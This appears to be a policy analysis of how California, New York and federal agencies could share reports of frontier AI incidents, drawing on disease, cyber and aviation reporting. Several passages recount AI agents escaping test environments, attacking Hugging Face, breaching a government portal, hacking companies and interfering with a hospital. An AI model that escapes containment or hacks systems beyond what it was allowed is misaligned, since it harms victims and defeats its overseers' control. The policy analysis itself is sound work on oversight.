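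The most successful reform was automating case reports from electronic health records. Before the pandemic, 187 health care facilities sent these reports to health departments automatically. By May 2023, more than 25,400 did, CDC told Congress. A legal order to the federal government achieved much less. Since 2006, Congress has required the federal health department to build a national network that shows health threats in nearly real time. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the network still didn't exist, and in February 2026 all 12 of GAO's recommendations for fixing this remained open. A law that names a federal recipient for AI reports could also achieve little if nobody funds the system or takes charge of it.

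### What AI reporting could borrow

Shared definitions would be the easiest part of disease reporting to copy, since California and New York already list almost the same incidents. State epidemiologists can also revise their list every year without a new federal law, and the AI laws have no similar process. Cal OES and DFS can't change their legislatures' definitions of what a developer must report, but they can agree on which reports warrant an urgent call to a federal agency, and they could revise that agreement whenever a new kind of incident appeared.

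A duty officer reachable by phone at any hour would also help. A Florida doctor in 2001 knew whom to call, and a state epidemiologist today can call one number about any urgent disease. The FBI and CDC advise officials to meet their counterparts, sign an agreement and hold joint exercises before an emergency, and they stress that the agreement should come before the exercises. This advice would suit an office like DFS, whose staff may never have dealt with the FBI about an escaped model.

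The funding for disease reporting is harder to copy for AI. CDC pays states to build reporting systems, whereas Trump's December 2025 order threatens to withhold broadband money from some states over their AI laws. Even a small grant to Cal OES and DFS, on condition that they phone a federal agency about serious incidents, would probably achieve more than a threat. A grant would also avoid doubt about whether the Constitution lets Congress order states to hand over information, since Congress has much more freedom to attach conditions to grants.

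### Where the comparison breaks down

More than 3,000 state and local agencies take part in disease reporting, according to CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers and two state offices, with Illinois joining in January 2027. CDC can follow a salmonella outbreak even if half the cases go unreported, because the other half show the trend. But a federal agency may miss the only serious AI incident of the year if a developer doesn't report an escaped model.

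Removing names doesn't work for AI either. CDC rarely needs to know who a patient is to see that measles is spreading in a county, but an FBI agent trying to find copies of a model needs the developer's name before almost anything else. There are also so few companies that a competitor might guess the developer from a description of the model, even if the report left out the name.

Doctors also have less to lose by reporting, because a doctor who reports anthrax is not usually admitting a mistake, while a developer that reports a model's escape is often describing its own failure to regulators and future plaintiffs. Laboratories must report many of the same cases as doctors, so some cases that doctors don't report still reach the state. North Carolina received reports of a larger share of cases after it extended the duty to laboratories. No outside laboratory routinely sees an AI developer's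 logs. The nearest equivalents are victims, hosting companies and independent evaluators, none of which has to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The confidentiality rules also differ. Federal health privacy rules let a hospital share a patient's details with someone able to prevent a serious and imminent threat, so officials can settle whether sharing is legal before an emergency. Cal OES has to weigh the risks each time it forwards an AI incident report.

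The most important difference is that CDC helps the states that report to it. It can send experts, test samples and tell a health department whether other states have seen the same illness. This help is probably a large part of why a voluntary system has lasted so long. A Cal OES official who phones a federal agency about an AI model can't count on similar help. Even the Commerce Department's testing center, which knows the most about the models, has no duty to respond.

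### The smallest version California and New York could set up

Cal OES and DFS could still set up the most useful part, an urgent telephone call, through a short written agreement with one federal agency. They would need no new state law, since each office can adopt such a procedure itself. The Constitution requires Congress to approve some agreements between states, but the Supreme Court has limited this requirement to agreements that increase state power at federal expense, which a promise to share information hardly does.

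The agreement could borrow CDC's tiers:

| Deadline after the state receives a report | Type of incident | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | A danger that is still developing, such as an escaped model, stolen weights or help with a weapon | Phones the federal duty officer with the developer's name, a contact there and a one-sentence description |
| 24 hours | The immediate danger has passed, but other developers may have the same weakness | Phones, then sends a short written summary |
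| Every three months | Everything else, including near misses that developers reported voluntarily | Sends a summary without company names |

The federal agency would have to promise to answer calls at any hour, record them, tell other agencies that could act, and let the state know what happened. CISA and the FBI already run 24-hour operations centers, so either could start without building a new one. The agency would also give the written promise of confidentiality that California needs. The agreement could identify the duty officers as people with a "specific need to know", which might settle the doubt over reports about internal use of models. Someone could still request the federal notes under FOIA, which is a good reason to keep the first call short.

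Federal paperwork rules shouldn't be much of an obstacle. CDC needs approval from the White House budget office before it can receive data on a newly listed disease, even though states send the data voluntarily. But approval is usually required only when there are ten or more respondents, and an AI agreement with two or three states would fall well below that number.

The cost would be modest. Cal OES already runs a 24-hour warning center for earthquakes and fires, and its staff could take a developer's call and pass it on. DFS would probably have to borrow another state agency's night staff.

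In the March 2027 example, DFS receives the developer's report by 4 March and would phone the federal duty officer within four hours. The FBI could ask the hosting companies to preserve their records that evening, three days before one of the copies interferes with a hospital. Cal OES might not receive its own report until 16 March, so the agreement should also require the two state offices to call each other.

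The arrangement would not lower the high reporting threshold, so after the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the state would probably still have had nothing to pass on. A federal agency could also refuse to sign, and this administration has challenged one state's AI law in court. But the agency would give up very little by signing, since it would gain early warnings without taking on any power over the states or the companies.

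Having so few developers could even be an advantage. For some diseases, health officials contact laboratories to ask about new cases instead of waiting for reports, a method known as active surveillance. Cal OES could contact all the large developers in an afternoon. When Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. If a federal duty officer had passed the report to Cal OES, and Cal OES had phoned each large developer, OpenAI might have checked its logs and stopped its test sooner.

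## Should one federal agency receive the reports, or several?

One federal agency should probably receive the first report of an AI incident, so that a developer whose model has escaped doesn't have to work out which office to call. Other agencies could respond, investigate and impose penalties, and companies may be more candid if the agency they report to can't punish them. Lawmakers, officials and researchers have proposed five kinds of recipient: CISA, the Commerce Department's testing center (CAISI), a defense or intelligence body, a new independent investigator, and whichever agency has authority over the particular harm.

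Two OpenAI cases suggest that naming a recipient matters. When one of the company's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). But OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which EU law names as the recipient for serious AI incidents. It is unclear whether the law required that report. No public record shows OpenAI telling a US agency about the same attack. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Office can also investigate developers, and it opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

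### The candidates and their supporters

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran chose CISA for their kill switch bill. CISA already takes cyber reports day and night, and CIRCIA will require it to share many of them with other agencies within 24 hours, so it could handle AI incident reports the same way. *Breaking The Silence in Cyberspace*, a law journal note, proposes that organizations report cyber incidents jointly to CISA and the FBI. Joint reporting would suit an escaped model, since the technicians who help victims and the agents who can get a warrant would receive the same report at the same time. CISA is a poorer choice when nobody has attacked a computer network, for example when a model has helped someone with a pathogen.

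The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have sent reports to CAISSI. As a technical clearinghouse, CAISSI could compare reports from different developers, test whether other models had the same flaw, and write a warning that engineers could use. It is probably the civilian agency best able to do that work. But it has a small staff and can't order a company to do anything, and there is no public sign that it has anyone on duty overnight.

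A defense or intelligence body seems the likely recipient, since the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force and a Pentagon official is building its reporting system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) makes a national security case for mandatory reporting and treats frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation. Intelligence agencies can protect a report about stolen weights and compare it with what they know about foreign hackers. But state officials, other developers and the public might never hear what went wrong. The 2025 proposal also covers only incidents after a model's deployment, so it would have missed the summer's attacks, which began in tests.

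CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, recommended an independent AI incident investigation agency in 2024. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't fine anyone. It has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967, according to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026). *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. An AI version of the NTSB would fill that gap. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which adapts the aviation model to cybersecurity, argues that a board achieves most by publishing its findings as fully as it can.

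An independent investigator would be slow, though. The NTSB often takes a year or more to explain a crash, and a hospital with a rogue model in its systems would need help sooner. The investigator would also be less independent than it sounds. The Department of Homeland Security launched a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modeled partly on the NTSB, and dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A few months later, President Trump removed an NTSB member before the member's term had ended.

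Under the fifth design, developers report directly to whoever can act. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, call for rapid reports to "appropriate government authorities and affected organizations". They argue that clear objectives, authority and accountability matter more than which body leads. The October guidance on control incidents is similarly open, with channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, as Hoefer notes. Direct reporting works well when one agency clearly has jurisdiction, as the FDA does over a faulty diagnostic tool, but badly for an escaped model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

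The table rates each design as things stand in December 2026. The ratings are judgments, and a well-written law could improve several of them.

| Recipient | Speed | Technical skill | Power to act | Secrecy | Independence from the White House | Candor from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Good | Strong on networks, weaker on model behavior | Can warn and help, but not order | Good for reports that CIRCIA covers | Low | Fair |
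| CAISSI | Doubtful at night | Strong, but few staff | None | Fair | Low | Good, if enforcers don't see the report |
| Defense or intelligence body | Good | Strong on hacking and foreign threats | Mostly through other agencies | Very good | Very low | Mixed |
| Independent investigator | Quick to start, slow to finish | Would have to recruit | Could demand evidence, but not order a fix | Fair, since it publishes findings | Highest, on paper | Good, if courts can't use its findings |
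| Agency with power over the harm | Best when the owner is obvious | Varies | Strongest | Varies | Usually low | Poor, because the reader can punish |

A developer's lawyers will be least willing to write to the agencies with the most power over it, which is a good reason to divide the work. CISA could take the first call and be required to phone the FBI and CAISI immediately, while a separate body investigated the cause over the following months.

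### What duplicate cyber reporting costs

Cyber incident reporting is fragmented because each agency designs its own reporting duty. Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) quotes the federal government's count of 13 separate forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in July 2026 that 37 agencies had issued 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's analysis. That total overstates the reporting problem, because many of the rules cover things other than incident reporting. Of the 19 that GAO attributes to energy, only two require incident reports.

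GAO has also held panels on harmonizing the rules. At the third, on 16 July 2026, participants from finance said they had to report a single incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours and under the SEC's rules within four business days. CIRCIA would add a third deadline, and each regime defines an incident differently. Participants from energy and health care had similar complaints.

This is fairly weak evidence of how burdensome duplication is. The panel had only six industry representatives and lasted three hours, and GAO chose the participants from organizations that had already commented on the rules. Nobody on the panel represented the agencies that use the reports. Still, the problem is easy to imagine at an AI laboratory, where the engineer who best understands an escaped model may be the only person able to answer every agency's questions.

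Electric utilities can partly avoid duplicate work by using the Energy Department's incident form to file the reports that the grid's security standard requires. Several agencies could likewise receive AI reports without much extra work for developers if the agencies shared a form and a portal. The burden comes mainly from different forms, definitions and deadlines, and much less from the number of people who read the report.

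The same grid standard shows the risk of setting a high reporting threshold. Utilities filed 16 reports in its first four years, and none met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. Cal OES could see similar results under SB 53.

### Deciding what each report is for

Healey argues that governments will never harmonize their reporting rules until they understand why they want the information. An agency should first decide what action or decision a report will support, because that purpose determines how soon the report is due and what it must contain.

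Applied to AI incidents, this approach suggests several different reports:

| Purpose | Suitable deadline | Essential contents | Best first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an incident that is still going on | Hours, by phone | Developer's name, a contact, where the model is running | CISA and the FBI |
| Warn others with the same weakness | A few days | Technical description of the failure | CAISSI |
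| Learn why the safeguards failed | Weeks, with later updates | Logs, timeline, results of tests | Independent investigator |
| Decide whether the company broke the law | Flexible, once the evidence is safe | Preserved records of what staff knew and did | Regulator or attorney general |

California's 15-day report doesn't serve any of these purposes well. It arrives too late to stop most incidents, and engineers can learn very little from a short statement that needn't name the model. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure has the opposite problem of treating every incident as an emergency.

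*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara from the AI governance think tank GovAI, focuses on learning from incidents. Kara recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious events would get an independent investigation. The developer would have to plan a fix, the authorities would check that it had made the changes, and other developers would hear the lessons.

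Two of Kara's recommendations would help whichever agency Congress chose to receive the reports. One is to specify what data developers must preserve, since an investigator can't reconstruct an escape from deleted logs. The other is to make attribution of AI agents more reliable, so that a victim like Hugging Face can tell law enforcement whose agent is attacking it.

### How aviation collects near misses

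Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. Hospital studies cited in Papernotes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that fewer than 1 percent of safety events caused serious injury, while 82 percent caused none. A federal agency that waits for serious harm may therefore see very few of the failures it could learn from.

The aviation industry learned from a 1974 crash that airlines need to share safety warnings. That December, a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ground after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

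The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot's report to NASA carries a detachable strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions before they return the strip, which proves that the pilot filed on time. They remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offenders don't qualify.

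CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* gives a pilot's first-hand account of using the system after flying into restricted airspace near a California airport. Another radio call had blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nobody was hurt, and punishing the pilot would have done little to prevent the next misunderstanding. The article argues that confidential AI reports will earn trust only if they also produce lessons for the public.

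It is hard to say how many lives the system has saved. Bauranov gives fatal accident rates of 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Most of that hundredfold improvement came before NASA received its first report, so better aircraft, training and investigations must explain it. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and investigations have also kept improving.

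Copying NASA's system for AI would also be difficult. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing names would protect an AI developer poorly, as it would in a system modeled on disease reporting. A pilot also usually reports a personal mistake, while a laboratory's report may describe decisions by many people, including executives who chose to keep a test running. The most useful feature to copy is a recipient that understands the technology and can't punish anyone. CAISSI comes close, but it belongs to the department that put export controls on Anthropic's models.

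A private version might come sooner. SAFE, a scheme proposed weeks after the Hugging Face attack, would have companies send a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. But the reports would go to the alliance behind the scheme, and filing them would give companies no legal protection.

### Candor against enforcement

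A company that expects punishment can easily protect itself by deciding that the event wasn't reportable, or by having lawyers write a report that reveals almost nothing. Either way, the government would learn less than it would from a frank phone call. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* therefore argued that companies should have to report significant breaches but be able to do so "without fear of punishment". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, also pointed to aviation's limited immunity as a way to encourage voluntary reports.

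Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, argued in September that some of this fear comes from companies misunderstanding how agents handle incident information (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). The bureau uses the data to help victims as well as to investigate. If Leatherman is right, a clear written promise could improve reporting without any new immunity. But a company may still reasonably worry about other agencies that see its report.

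Full immunity would give companies less reason to pay for good containment. Suppose a developer's managers know for months that a test environment is connected to the internet, and an AI agent then breaks into a hospital's computer systems. If a report gave the managers complete protection, they could file one that evening and escape responsibility for ignoring the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in September, when he rejected the idea that the government should shield AI laboratories from liability: "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

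The administration has since moved toward protecting companies that report incidents. In October, the White House favored lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In a 7 December memo, it told regulators to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" about cybersecurity (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*).

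An agency can promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it, but California's Attorney General or a victim could still sue. Only Congress could protect the developer from legal action by anyone, and it would then have to decide whether the victim of an attack, such as a hospital, should lose its right to compensation so that engineers elsewhere could learn from the attack.

Fear of punishment also doesn't explain every late report. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI admitted it should have given Australia preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A short deadline for a first call, followed by a fuller report, would address that delay. The same article says Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Immunity might have led Google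 to disclose this sooner, but a penalty for not reporting might have too.

The best compromise is probably to protect the report and leave the company's conduct open to investigation. Regulators couldn't quote the report against the company, but they could still subpoena the company's logs. CIRCIA and Moran's reporting bill both take roughly this approach. Congress could add the conditions used in aviation, so that a company would lose the protection if it had acted deliberately, reported late or destroyed evidence. It could also keep a stiff penalty for hiding an incident altogether.

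### What a pilot could settle

Some of these disagreements are about factual questions that nobody has tested yet. Nobody knows whether CISA's staff would recognize an urgent report about model behavior, how much time three separate filings would take from engineers containing an escape, or whether a safe harbor would lead companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide.

An inexpensive exercise could answer the first two questions. A developer could send the same invented report of an escaped model to CISA, CAISSI and the Force's contact on a Saturday night. Observers would time how long each copy took to reach someone able to call the hosting company, and count how often the developer had to repeat an answer. A second invented report, about help with a pathogen, would show whether staff at an office built for cyber incidents knew whom to call.

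Safe harbors need a longer trial, as GovAI recommends. The 12 months in the December memo could serve as one if agencies recorded what they received. A better measure than the number of reports would be the share of incidents discovered by victims, journalists or state investigators that the developer had already reported. The number of reports might rise only because models were misbehaving more often. There are so few large developers that most of the data would have to come from near misses, and the result would still be rough.

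Other disagreements are about values, so better data would narrow them but not settle them. Even if a safe harbor doubled the number of reports, people could still object to sparing a negligent company. Some will want an elected president's staff to direct the response to a national emergency, while others will want the investigator to be independent of the president in case the company at fault is a political ally. Secrecy raises a similar conflict, because details that would help other laboratories fix a weakness could also help a foreign government exploit it. Congress has to make those choices, but the Super Intelligence Force could run the Saturday-night exercise before its 120 days end in February.
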